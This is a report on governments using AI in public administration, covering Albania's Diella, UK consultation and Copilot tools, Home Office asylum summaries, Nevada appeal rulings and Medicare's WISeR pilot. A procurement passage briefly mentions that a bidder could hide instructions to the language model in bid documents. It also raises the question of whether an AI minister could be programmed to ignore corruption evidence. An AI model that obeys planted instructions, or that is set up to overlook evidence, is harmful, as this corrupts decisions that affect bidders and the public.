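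The actress Anila Bisha, who supplied Diella's face and voice, is in a separate dispute with the government over their use. According to Shehu, she was watching the presentation of the new government when Diella appeared as a minister, and she says she never consented to this use of her image and voice. Anliker reports that her contract covered only the chatbot and ended in 2025. Bisha sued, and the government called the lawsuit absurd. The case was before a court in February 2026.

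The lawsuit is about consent and has little to do with whether AI can judge a bid. But it shows that "Diella" is mainly a name and a face, which the government can attach to different software. If Bisha won, the government might have to find a new face, but it could keep the software. It could also replace the model behind the avatar without the public noticing.

### Can software prevent corruption?

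Rama's case for an AI minister is easy to understand in a country where prosecutors have brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials. *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (Arab News, 2025) quotes him as saying that Diella "has no cousins" and that cousins "are a big issue in Albania". Diella also needs no salary and has no personal interests. Unlike a human official, it has no relatives to favour and no children who could be threatened.

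Corruption is easier when an official meets the bidders, handles their documents and can reject a bid for a missing certificate. If software collected the certificates, that official would have fewer opportunities to demand a bribe. A procurement expert interviewed by Brojka thought AI could limit outside influence on the evaluation of bids and replace vague ratings such as "sufficient" with numerical ones. Both changes could make favouritism harder to hide.

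The main objection is that people still choose the criteria. Suppose a ministry wants a new records system. Firm A asks for 8 million and has five years of experience, while Firm B asks for 10 million and has ten years. The software scores price and experience separately. On each, the better offer gets full marks and the other gets a proportionate share.

| Points available | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
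|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for price, 20 for experience | 80 + 10 = 90 | 64 + 20 = 84 | Firm A |
| 50 for price, 50 for experience | 50 + 25 = 75 | 40 + 50 = 90 | Firm B |

The software calculates correctly in both cases. An official who owes Firm B a favour could steer the contract to it without entering false data, either by setting the weights or by requiring a certificate that only Firm B holds. This would be harder if AI drafted the requirements, but somebody would still have to specify what the ministry needed and approve the draft.

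Threats can also determine who wins a contract before the software evaluates any bids. If Firm A is too frightened to bid, Firm B will win even if the evaluation is perfect. Prosecutors allege that something close to this happened at AKSHI. Software might detect that a market with many suppliers keeps producing only one or two bids, but somebody independent would have to investigate why.

Brojka warns that a model trained on tenders with hidden corruption could learn to prefer the companies that won them. It would repeat the old favouritism and make it look legitimate. She recommends removing suspicious tenders from the training data, which would help with known cases but not with undetected corruption. A general-purpose language model that follows written criteria would depend less on old Albanian awards, but a bidder could try to trick it, for example by hiding instructions to the model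 in the bid documents.

The people who build and supply the system also have influence. According to Alfapress, an Albanian news site, the *New York Times* reported that the AKSHI case had raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or use inaccurate data. Dr Hoxhaj, an expert the newspaper interviewed, replied that "only time will tell". He said the government had not interfered with the investigation and saw the exposure of the suspects as a good sign.

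AI can still be useful against corruption. Brojka cites Alice, a system Brazil's federal comptroller developed to detect fraud and manage risk in real time, and an early-warning tool for suspicious tenders in Spain. These programs help people scrutinise awards that other people have made. A mistaken warning wastes some of an investigator's time, which is less serious than a company losing a contract through a mistaken award. Using AI this way also leaves the criteria open to challenge. However, Brojka infers that Albania's legal changes are meant to make officials' work easier, not to improve public scrutiny.

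Rama argues that procurement has already improved greatly. In his November 2026 speech he said that the share of procedures in which officials negotiated with a supplier without a competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania achieved the gains with conventional reforms, before Diella had any role in tenders. The figures don't rule out rigging, because a tender can be public and attract several bids even if the winner has been agreed in advance.

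### A minister without a decision

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, borrows the phrase "avatar democracy" for a system in which accountability becomes a performance. The phrase fits the speech in parliament better than it fits the decree, which at least made a real politician responsible. The promise may also have been useful in drawing attention to how Albania awards contracts.

Diella's ministerial title is almost worthless as evidence about delegation. The prime minister included Diella in his cabinet presentation, but no one has shown that it influenced a single contract award. At the US National Endowment for the Humanities, ChatGPT had no office or public role, yet a one-word answer from it could be enough to end a grant. A count of government announcements would rank Albania far ahead of the United States, although the endowment had delegated much more of the work.

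Albania could therefore still abandon its plan with little disruption. No public body has been shown to depend on AI to evaluate bids, so dropping Diella's title would not leave a tender without someone to judge it. That could change once the Centralised Purchasing Operator has the new system and officials grow used to its assessments. The procurement staff who answered Brojka's questions receive regular technology training that includes AI, but it is unclear whether the training covers using AI in government decisions. Her procurement expert wanted such training so that officials would still know enough to question the software.

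## What work have AI assistants taken over from civil servants?

Albania gave an AI character a title before there were any tenders for it to judge. The British government, by contrast, has given officials AI tools for ordinary office work, such as summarising documents, writing up meetings and sorting letters from the public. These tools mostly prepare material for officials, which is level one.

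### The Humphrey tools

In January 2025 the UK government announced Humphrey, a package of five tools named after the civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built the tools, and Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* describes what each one does. The Incubator's page *Building better government* gives most of the user figures below. Those for Minute come from the government's *Innovation and prototyping*.

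| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | The public's written answers to a consultation | A list of themes, with each answer sorted under them | Policy teams, in tests on 26 live consultations |
| Parlex | Debates, parliamentary questions and committee hearings | What members of parliament have said on a topic | More than 700 officials |
| Minute | A recorded meeting | A transcript and a summary | Public servants, including 400 in a trial at 22 local authorities |
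| Lex | A question about the law in plain English | A summary of the relevant laws, with citations | Policy officials and people who draft laws |
| Redbox | Questions, instructions and documents | Summaries, drafts and briefing notes | More than 6,000 officials, until the team retired it in 2025 |

An official can check a summary from Lex by opening the laws it cites. Omissions are harder to notice. If Minute leaves an objection out of a summary, only someone who attended the meeting or reads the transcript will know.

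### How Consult sorts public opinion

British ministers often ask the public to comment on a policy before settling it. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then read every response and record which themes it mentions. The counts help ministers see what people care about most.

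Consult first generates a long list of themes from all the responses and condenses it. Policy officials then merge, split, add or reword themes until they approve the list. Finally, a language model matches each answer to the approved themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

The second step gives officials considerable influence over the result. In Scotland, they split a theme about all legally protected groups into one theme for each group. The UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* says officials sometimes kept less common themes from the long list because they considered them particularly important. These choices can make a concern visible to ministers or hide it inside a broader category. Officials made such choices before AI too, but usually after reading a sample of the answers themselves.

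### How Consult compares with people

The evaluations use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (P), the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer also chose, with recall (R), the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a woman writes that clinics offering lip fillers should need a licence, because her sister caught an infection and had nobody to complain to. A reviewer marks "safety" and "complaints", but the tool marks only "safety". Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the tool scores 0.67 on this answer. Its overall score is its average across all answers.

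*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of Consult on a live consultation, about Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the answers between them and corrected Consult's sorting where they disagreed. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer and changed nothing in 60 per cent of them. The average F1 score between Consult's sorting and the officials' corrected version was 0.76, slightly below the 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier test.

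Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections hardly affected the ranking of themes, which matters more to ministers than exact counts. But in their example question, the top two themes changed places. Consult counted 318 answers for the first and 277 for the second, while the corrected figures were 250 and 329. A briefing based on Consult's figures would have given ministers a different answer about the public's main concern. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

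Consult also rarely identified points that fitted none of the themes. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' "other" labels were mistakes. The officials later found that Consult's original long list of themes had covered most of the missing points, and they thought they should have trusted that list more.

The largest test concerned the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) planned changes to disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.82 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.71 against each other. Consult performed about equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities.

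These scores don't show that Consult sorts answers better than people do, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. If two reviewers each leave 73 of 100 answers unchanged, as the DWP's reviewers did on average, and choose independently which ones to change, only about 53 answers will be left unchanged by both. The reviewers will therefore probably agree with Consult more often than with each other, even if Consult is wrong.

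The two DWP scores also come from different rounds of checking, and officials revised the themes in between. Scores could differ greatly between rounds. On answers organised by a campaign, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first round and about 0.86 in the second. Better themes may explain the improvement, or the second group of reviewers may have accepted Consult's answers more readily. The evaluation doesn't separate these explanations.

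In a fairer test, people sort the answers without seeing the tool's choices. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test of a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation.

| Test | What people did | Tool's F1 score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.76 |
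| Consult, disability benefits | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.93 |
| Transport tool, blind test | Sorted the answers independently | 0.75 |

The two transport scores come from different consultations, so reviewers' deference to the tool may explain only part of the gap. The blind score is still the best guide to how closely such a tool matches people working alone. Where several people had sorted the same answers, the tool generally matched their choices at least as closely as they matched one another's. It was less reliable at finding themes, and missed 41 of the 165 that people had identified in the blind test.

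The UK government's publicity has exaggerated Consult's fairly good record. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes how Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It compares the 83 per cent of cases in which Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers with the 55 per cent in which the groups agreed with each other. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. According to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of responses, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 55 per cent.

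### Who still reads the responses?

In a press release about the Scottish test, the UK government promised that officials would always use a dashboard to review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them. This does not necessarily mean that they read every response. Officials in Scotland checked them all, but said they would prefer not to. For the water review, Consult took two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they presumably checked a sample.

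The DWP also used samples to decide whether Consult was good enough to analyse the whole consultation. Outside those samples, the tool could sort an answer without anyone checking it. That is level four for that small task, although ministers still decided the policy. The Department for Transport recommends that checking how its tool has sorted individual answers should be optional, and that staff should spend their time on the list of themes and on interpreting the results.

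Checking a sample is a reasonable use of staff time, since one wrongly sorted answer among thousands hardly matters and a good sample should reveal a common error. The greater danger, as with American comments on proposed rules, is missing a single important argument, and a sample is unlikely to reveal that omission. The water review team partly addressed this by reading stakeholders' responses in detail. Members of the public may also expect more checking than staff do. One person quoted in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, which gathered public views on Consult, liked "the constant checking of it".

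The time savings depend on how much staff still read. The government hopes to save 75,000 working days a year, but that is its estimate of all the time spent analysing consultations by hand, so it could save that much only if nobody spent any time on themes or checks. When the science and technology department used the software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report.

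Consult's influence on policy is also hard to isolate. The government dropped its most disputed benefit change, to the eligibility rules for Personal Independence Payment, while the disability consultation was still under way, so Consult could not have analysed all the responses by then. The tool has not spread quickly. In 2026 its developers were not accepting new consultations and planned a wider launch in 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

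### Do general assistants save time?

Most officials who use AI have a general assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to programs like Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial with 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey and estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

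The true average for all 20,000 was probably lower, because people who were not using Copilot seem to have been less likely to answer the survey. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used it, whereas usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, found no measurable gain in productivity from Copilot. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent of which went to volunteers. In 300 diaries, staff recorded each task for which they used Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost.

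Copilot saved staff a little time on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and generating images took longer with it. Although 72 per cent were satisfied with it, the department found no evidence that the time saved had made them more productive. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement either. The average licence holder used Copilot only about once per working day, so a large effect was unlikely.

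The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst who didn't know which people had used it scored the results. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that people made slides about seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions. The full trial doesn't rule out an effect on productivity either, since a small gain would be hard to detect in one department over three months.

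The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a longer trial with 3,549 staff. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 people without Copilot, according to its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) gives the average time saving as 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate more credible than one from a survey of users alone, but both groups were judging their own work. The trial focused on staff in central offices, so it provides little evidence about caseworkers.

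The evidence on StateChat, the US State Department's chatbot, is weaker. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Gray Barrett, an official there, estimated in October 2026 that it saves people about two hours a week. That is 24 minutes a day, close to the British figures, but the article mentions no measurement behind the estimate. Redbox users also estimated that they saved two hours a week on the task they used it for most, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*. The similarity is weak confirmation, since people may guess two hours because it sounds plausible.

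Researchers can measure savings more reliably when a tool produces something they can inspect. The Incubator for AI examined more than 400 digital planning records made with Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into data for local authorities. Extract often produced a good draft, but people had to correct it. Even with those corrections, the team estimated that Extract could cut the total time by about half.

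US agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses and mark some as high-impact. The number of entries can show that AI is spreading, but not how much work it has taken over, because a chatbot with thousands of users and a tool that one office is trying out may each be a single entry. The inventories depend on agencies to report what they use, and the housing department's list left out SweetREX.

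### Can officials still do the work without AI?

In the British Copilot trials, the Government Digital Service asked officials how they would feel about losing the tool. It found that 82 per cent would not want to go back to working without it, and 63 per cent believed their productivity would fall. Officials could give these answers even if their skills were intact. The trials did not test whether officials had lost any skill, but a department could do so by asking regular users to write a briefing without Copilot and comparing it with work they did before they had the tool.

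Some participants worried about depending on AI for critical thinking. More than 2,000 government staff tried Copilot in Australia, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports a fear that it could leave staff without "deep knowledge of topics". That could happen if junior officials learn a subject by reading hundreds of letters and then stop reading them. But trials of three to six months are too short to show this, and they measured time savings and satisfaction, not whether departments hired or trained fewer junior staff.

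Some of the people who lose practice at analysing consultations may work outside government, since departments often pay external consultants up to £100,000 to analyse one consultation. If the AI tool Consult replaces these consultants, a department could return to the old method by rehiring them, as long as they still offer the service.

The government withdrew Redbox, an AI assistant that thousands of officials used. Its developers stopped work on it because Microsoft and other companies had begun to offer similar assistants, often within existing contracts, and officials could switch to those. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, which it had adapted for sensitive material, and renamed it DBT Assist.

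When Redbox was retired, officials switched to other AI assistants. This suggests that departments can change suppliers without much trouble, at least for general office work. It remains unknown whether officials could have gone back to working without an assistant, because they never had to.

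## When an official must approve the AI's draft, who decides the case?

Governments in Britain and the United States have begun to use AI on decisions about individuals, including asylum claims, unemployment appeals and requests for medical treatment. A mistake in an asylum claim can send someone back to danger, whereas a consultation tool that puts one answer among thousands under the wrong theme has little effect on the overall result. The governments stress that a person approves the outcome, or at least every refusal, but an official can sign a decision without controlling it.

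### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews asylum claimants about why they fear returning home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A language model writes a short summary of it, which the caseworker is supposed to read alongside the full evidence. A second tool answers questions about the claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's own policy notes. The caseworker then decides the claim. Neither tool recommends an outcome, so both work at level one.

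The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who used the tools in 2024 with colleagues who didn't. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries got through the transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a separate pilot, the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The department's quality checkers approved a similar share of decisions with and without each tool.

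This last result is less reassuring about the summaries than it seems, because specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers decide after someone else has removed the bad summaries.

Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summaries followed in April 2026. Specialists now check only a sample of summaries. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 of those, equal to 15 per cent of the original sample, failed a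 second time.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the marking differs. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary now fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or score it low for consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for this cannot make it fail. The official failure rate may therefore miss some of the omissions that matter most to a claimant.

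Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3 per cent of summaries. The true share is probably slightly higher, because the estimate assumes four full months of use but the tool went live on 27 April. If the specialists chose summaries at random, the 203 they checked are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, but checking so few prevents almost none of the bad summaries from reaching caseworkers.

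### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Norris (2026), the minister responsible at the time, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only as far as the summary replaces that reading. This slightly overstates the problem, because some caseworkers used the summary to refresh their memory, and people read faster when they know the outline. A caseworker could still read 50 pages in 49 minutes, at about a page a minute. But some caseworkers may have read everything while others skimmed, and an average would not show the difference.

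A caseworker who doubts a statement in the summary has to search the transcript for its source. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, and some users said the summaries saved them little time as a result. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. If 15 per cent of summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received thousands of them. They may have spotted many and relied on the transcript instead without reporting them, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how many they missed.

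Claimants would be well placed to notice an omission from the summary. They can correct the interview record, but Illingworth reports that they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI.

The search tool gets less scrutiny. Norris said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. However, its users get references and have to open the full country note, which makes errors easier to find.

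Both tools remained in use in October 2026, when Open Rights Group called for their suspension. The group found that monthly initial asylum decisions since April were about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the time between interview and decision had risen by 29 per cent. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could explain both findings, so they don't show that the tools slow caseworkers down. The independent inspector of borders and immigration had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised to publish new evaluations.

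### Draft rulings on unemployment appeals

Nevada's system works at level two, because it proposes the outcome. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing by video. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that a Google system then compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee receives this as a draft ruling, verifies the findings and the cited law, and signs.

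Officials said the system could produce a ruling in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without AI, a ruling takes between ten minutes and several hours. The system would therefore slow down the ten-minute cases, while a three-hour case would take at most 35 minutes, if half an hour is enough to check the ruling. The system could save the most time on complicated cases, which also need the most careful review.

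A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the state would get its savings only if the review were "very cursory". This is probably too pessimistic about long cases, since checking a good draft can take less time than writing one. The critic also overlooks that Nevada's referees, unlike many reviewers, have already heard the witnesses. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a referee who has done much of the work of studying the case before the recommendation arrives has less reason to accept it blindly. The state could strengthen this safeguard by having referees record a provisional outcome before they open the draft.

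Nevada's contract with Google, approved in August 2024, required 90 per cent of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. Christopher Sewell, the head of the employment agency, said that developers had fixed both problems but that training the system was taking much longer than expected. The agency had wanted to use it since summer 2024, but in March 2026 was still preparing to launch it. The agency also abandoned a separate plan to use AI for invoices because the results were disappointing. These decisions suggest that the agency could hold back a system that didn't work well enough.

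*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, later described the appeals system as in use and noted that claimants can't opt out. The 90 per cent figure is a contract condition, not a result from live cases.

### What happens to 90 wrong drafts

Suppose a system that just exceeds Nevada's minimum writes 1,000 draft rulings, and 90 of them are wrong. Referees review every draft and catch a third of the errors. They correct those 30 and sign the other 60, which then look exactly like the 910 that were right from the start.

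The table varies the quality of the review and of the system.

| 1,000 drafts | Errors caught | Correct drafts made wrong | Drafts changed | Wrong rulings signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 wrong, reviewers catch a third | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| The same, but reviewers also spoil 2 per cent of the correct drafts | 30 | 18 | 48 | 78 |
| 90 wrong, reviewers catch two thirds | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 30 wrong, reviewers catch them all | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

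Reviewers change the same number of drafts in the first and last rows, but one office signs 60 wrong rulings and the other signs none. Reviewers in the second row intervene more often than those in the first and do worse.

Claimants as a group are still better off with 60 wrong rulings if referees working alone would have made 80. The kind of error also matters. Tired referees make scattered mistakes, whereas a model that misreads one provision may do so in every case where that provision applies, and so harm the same sort of claimant each time.

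The Home Office's figures don't fit directly into this table. A mistake in a summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker has other evidence. No public figure shows how often a bad summary changes the outcome of a claim.

### Why reviewers might accept a wrong draft

Automation bias can take two forms. A reviewer may follow advice that the evidence contradicts, such as when a referee signs a draft that misstates what a witness said. A reviewer may also miss something because the system didn't mention it, which is the greater risk with an asylum summary.

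However, people more readily accept a recommendation that fits what they already believe, in particular a stereotype about a group. Researchers call this selective adherence. For example, an official who already suspects a claimant of lying may welcome a draft that supports the suspicion and scrutinise one that doesn't.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), tested both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias.

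The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It again made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

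These results leave open whether people defer too much to machines, because the comparison was with a human expert, and people who defer too much to both would show no difference. The participants also judged a short prediction, whereas a referee receives pages of legal reasoning. Fluent reasoning could make a wrong answer more persuasive, or give the referee more statements to check.

Interviews also suggest that blind acceptance is uncommon. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about algorithmic decision tools and found that most combined a tool's output with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. In the Home Office pilot, no interviewed caseworker thought the summary had influenced their decisions, though people who rely on a tool without noticing would say the same.

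The Home Office pilot is among the few trials in which caseworkers decided real claims with and without a language model. It measured time, quality and opinions, but it didn't test whether caseworkers noticed errors, because specialists had already removed the summaries they found errors in. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test other groups properly, so it could have missed selective adherence. The best clue about deference in Britain is still the Department for Transport's blind test of its consultation tool.

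### Medicare's contractors

In a US Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), the companies that run the AI earn money when patients do not get a requested treatment. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, traditionally let doctors carry out most procedures without advance approval. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed approval for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

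Hanson describes the process in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A doctor sends a request to the technology company responsible for the state. The company assesses the request, and CMS encourages companies to use AI for these assessments. A human clinician must review every denial. Doctors can then ask to discuss the case with a reviewer, and patients can appeal. It is unclear whether the clinicians typically study the whole medical record or mainly the system's reasons for the denial.

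The required review sensibly covers refusals, since a wrongful refusal can deprive a patient of care. But each company receives a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. CMS pays less to companies that score badly on quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. These rules weaken the incentive to refuse but do not remove it, because a company can still be paid for a wrongful refusal if the patient gives up without appealing.

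The Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to contractors. That finding would apply even if the contractors used no AI. CMS has not released the data needed to tell whether the contractors' software or their clinicians effectively control the decisions.

Human reviewers in Texas seem to have changed many outcomes rather than automatically accepting the first answer. The Washington Post reported that about 62 per cent of requests there were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Of every 38 requests that did not pass at first, physicians approved about 22. These figures also suggest that the first stage was too strict or lacked information, and patients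 had to wait while somebody corrected it.

Delays are the best-documented problem. In February 2026, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had not sent any decision letters. CMS also questioned patterns of denials in Washington State. Hospitals there said in April that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Some contractors blamed the rushed launch. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) draws on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. It describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that the warning letters themselves do not show that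 patients lost care they needed.

WISeR also affects cases that no reviewer sees. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) announced a study of the programme by researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that in the first six months, use of steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15 per cent compared with other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of other services did not change significantly. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped asking for approval. CMS chose these procedures because it considers many of them wasteful, so part of the reduction is what it wanted. But the study compares states with and without the whole programme, so it can't separate the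 effect of the AI from that of having to ask permission, which might have reduced use about as much on its own.

In July 2026, the Senate voted along party lines against a Democratic attempt to end WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in November.

### Can human review make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human review and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He argues that promising human review can also do harm, because it reassures the public and so lets agencies adopt systems that would otherwise look too risky. When a case goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the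 official who signed rather than the people who chose the system.

The Home Office has given answers that fit this description. In April 2026, an MP asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris pointed instead to the caseworkers' own review, replying that the tool followed the "Human in the Loop" principle and that caseworkers must read everything. He also mentioned quality checks on interviews and decisions, and plans for evaluation and feedback, but no step that would stop a bad summary from reaching a caseworker.

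One reply to Green is that people do catch errors when the review is well designed. Physicians in Texas overturned more than half of the initial refusals. Home Office specialists found enough faults to remove one summary in eleven from the pilot, and Nevada's staff noticed that their system was citing the wrong law. These reviewers knew the subject and were specifically assigned to find faults. An official who must also clear forty cases before the evening may catch fewer errors.

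Green can accept all of this, since he doesn't claim that people never catch errors. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to have a chance to object before the system is put into use. Nevada's trial on old appeals is a step in that direction, but it measured the system's accuracy, not how well referees could spot its mistakes.

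The more serious problem with his proposal is the harm caused by waiting. If referees alone would get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewed system gets 60 wrong, every month of delay produces avoidable errors, and claimants wait longer for their money. But an agency can know this only if it has measured both error rates, and few have. The evidence Green asks for would also show when his caution is unnecessary. Whether the law should require such evidence is a separate question from how well reviewers perform.

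### Which figures would show who decides?

An agency could start to check whether its officials have effective control by looking at records it probably already keeps, though no single figure would be enough to settle the question.

| Measure | Why it can mislead on its own | Figures in public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that reviewers change | A low share can mean a good system or careless review | Approval rates before and after physician review in Texas, from a newspaper |
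| Time spent on each case | A short review may be enough for a simple case | Averages from the British pilots and officials' estimates in Nevada |
| Success on appeal | Many people with a good case never appeal | British tribunal statistics on asylum appeals, not divided by use of AI |
| Errors caught in cases with a known answer | Test cases may be easier than real ones | None known for the three systems |
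| Differences between groups of claimants | The groups may have claims of different strength | Limited comparisons from the British pilots |

Appeals can understate an agency's errors. Suppose 40 of the 60 wrong rulings refuse money to people who qualify, and a quarter of those people appeal and win. The agency learns of only ten errors. A high success rate on appeal can also make errors look more common than they are. A letter to CMS from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites an official finding that private Medicare plans' refusals were overturned in 75 per cent of appeals, as evidence that initial refusals were often unfounded. But people are more likely to appeal if they expect to win, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all refusals were wrong.

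In the same letter, written in June 2026, DelBene and other House members asked CMS for most of the data a researcher would need. They asked what share of requests was refused in each state, how often doctors and patients appealed, how many refusals were overturned on appeal or after a conversation between physicians, and whether the reviewers were physicians and had relevant training. CMS had not published comprehensive data at the time. It had told Congress that contractors took between one and about three days to decide, but that includes time in a queue, so it doesn't show how long a clinician spent on a refusal.

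Unlike Nevada and CMS, Britain has published a proper evaluation of its pilots, but most of what is known about live use came from parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Neither asylum tool appears on the public register where departments are supposed to list their algorithms. The Home Office says development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

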